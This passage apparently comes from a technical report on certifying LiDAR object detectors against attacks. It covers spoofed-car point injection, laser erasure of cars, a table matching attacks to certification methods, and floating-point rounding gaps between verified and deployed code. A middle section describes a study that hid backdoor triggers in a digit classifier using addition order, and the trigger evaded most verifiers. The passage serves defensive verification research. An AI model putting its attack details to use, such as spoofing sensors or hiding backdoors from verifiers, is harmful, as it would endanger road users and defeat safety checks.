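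The limit of 200 points is also out of date. Sato and colleagues injected at least 1,000 points into the scanner of a vehicle driving at 60 km/h. Zhang, Panse and colleagues simulated an attack that inserted 100 to 1,000 points copied from real vehicles. The detectors accepted between 7% and 54% of these forged cars, depending on the detector and the setting.

Detectors that were more accurate on normal data tended to be easier to fool. The researchers suspect the cause is a common training method that pastes objects from one sweep into another, since this resembles the attack. Standard accuracy scores barely drop under the attack. The detector that accepted 54% of forged cars scored 74.1% under that attack and 74.4% on unaltered data.

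Xiao, Pan and colleagues considered hiding attacks less practical because they would require placing a printed object on the road. The laser experiments have largely overturned that argument. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) calls hiding the more dangerous kind of attack because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. Hiding does not always cause a collision, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, links it to one when the attack is sustained, the target is close and moving, and the vehicle relies mainly on LiDAR.

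### Matching attacks to guarantees

The table shows which of these attacks each of the four approaches could cover, not what anyone has certified for a complete LiDAR detector. "Network only" means a certificate that treats the set of occupied voxels as fixed. The proof must show that a real car stays detected, except in the last row, where it must show that no false car appears.

| Attack | Bound every stage | Network only | Smoothing | Masking and splitting |
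|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of a car's 200 points moves up to 1 cm | Covered if the bounds stay tight | Covered if no point changes voxel | Covered if about 92% of noisy runs find the car | Not covered |
| Every point in the sweep moves up to 1 cm | Covered if the bounds stay tight | Covered if no point changes voxel | Not covered | Not covered |
| Half of a car's points move toward its centre | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
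| Two points appear or disappear anywhere | Covered if the bounds stay tight | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if all five groups find the car |
| A laser erases a sector at least 10° from the car | Covered if the bounds stay tight | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the detector finds the car in a clean half-circle |
| A laser erases the car | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if a second LiDAR still detects it |
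| 200 added points imitate a car | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The conditions in the first two columns are demanding, and the smoothing result assumes 10 cm of noise. COMMIT's certificates for a turning car don't fit any of these rows because they cover a change in the scene rather than an attack on its points.

Masking fails in the last row because voting would need at least 401 groups to withstand 200 added points. PointCert used about that many for single objects, but that is far too many for a LiDAR sweep.

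A masking certificate against an attack remains valid under ordinary range noise because it compares the same sweep with and without the attack, and the noise is identical in both. It does not guarantee that the detector would still find the car if the noise were different.

Two measurements would show which rows matter most for a particular vehicle. The first is to park it in front of a stationary car, record 10,000 sweeps (about 17 minutes), and measure how far points move and how many appear or disappear between sweeps. This could be repeated in rain and fog. The second is to test the same scanner with real laser equipment, which Zhang, Panse and colleagues leave to future work. Researchers could then run all four approaches on the same sweeps and compare the share of cars each one certifies with the share that survives the strongest known attack.

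### When the program differs from the verified model

Rounding makes a deployed program's results differ from the verified network's by an amount that depends on the order of additions. In single precision, a 32-bit number format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Adding 512 ones together, then adding and subtracting 2²⁴, therefore gives 512, while starting with 2²⁴, adding the ones individually and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0.

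Szász and colleagues used such sums to hide triggers in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network's accuracy was normally 98.11% but fell to 0.11% when a trigger fired. They tested ten verifier set-ups, including four that used versions of CROWN. All ten detected the easiest trigger, which depended on the order of additions. None detected the trigger that depended on numerical precision or the one based on the sum of 512 ones.

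Some triggers depended on minor details of how the program ran. In one GPU set-up, processing ten images at a time instead of one raised the accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. The trigger with 512 ones did not fire in any of the eight environments tested, but a different order of additions could have set it off.

The experiment shows that a conventional proof is not enough if the network comes from an untrusted supplier. It does not measure how often ordinary rounding breaks a certificate, because its networks were built to deceive verifiers. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound for a deterministic program if it uses exactly the same order of additions, precision and rounding rules as the program.

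Another option is to verify the source code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on neural networks written as self-contained C programs. A LiDAR detector's parallel graphics code would probably be much harder to verify.

### Rounding and random choices in LiDAR code

The following examples apply these findings to LiDAR and are not published results. A point at 0.48 m lies on the boundary between pillars 2 and 3. Single precision stores the coordinate as about 0.47999999 and the pillar width of 0.16 m as about 0.159999996. Dividing the first by the second in single precision gives exactly 3, so the program puts the point in pillar 3. A verifier that divides the stored coordinate by exactly 0.16 gets about 2.9999999 and puts the point in pillar 2. The point's offset from its pillar's centre therefore differs by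 16 cm between the program and the verifier.

Such cases may be common. If a scanner reports coordinates in whole millimetres, about 1,250 of 100,000 evenly spread points lie exactly on a pillar boundary. When the certificate already allows points to move, extending each point's range by 0.1 mm more than covers this rounding error and hardly loosens the bounds.

The order of additions matters in pillar means and convolutions, because a graphics processor may add the terms in a different order on each run. A verifier doesn't need to find the worst order. Numerical analysis provides a simple limit that holds for every order. If n numbers have absolute values that add up to S, the rounding error in their sum is at most about

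(n − 1)·u·S,

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for single precision. For a sparse convolution that adds 432 products with S = 100, the limit is 0.0026. Widening the layer's interval by that amount on each side covers every order. For the trigger with 512 ones, the limit is over 1,000, so the verifier would see that the sum could be 0.

This approach works less well with 16-bit half precision, which some programs use to save time. The limit for the same convolution is then more than 20, which is too large for most certificates.

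*Real-Time And Robust 3D Object Detection with Roadside LiDARs* (2022) uses farthest point sampling, an alternative to random sampling in full pillars. It repeatedly selects the point farthest from those already chosen. With a fixed starting point and a rule for ties, it always selects the same points from the same list. If a masking defence uses random sampling, each copy needs its own fixed seed. If the copies shared a random number generator, an added point in one copy could change which points the program keeps in the next, even if the next one is clean.

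Smoothing and masking have an advantage here because they run the detector itself instead of a mathematical model of it. Their certificates can therefore cover the program's rounding, but only if the tests use the same program as the vehicle. Engineers might run noisy copies in batches of 100 during certification, while the vehicle processes one sweep at a time. The digit classifier's response to batch size shows that the results could differ.

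Engineers could measure the difference for a particular detector by running recorded sweeps repeatedly through the deployed program and comparing its voxel assignments, scores and boxes with those of the verified model. The tests should include every batch size and graphics processor that the vehicle might use. Suppose a certificate guarantees a score of at least 0.52 and the detector's threshold is 0.50. If a score in the deployed program is 0.03 lower than in the verified model, the certificate's margin of 0.02 is too small. If the differences never exceed 0.0001, the certificate probably still holds, but only a rounding bound that covers the whole program can prove this for untested sweeps.
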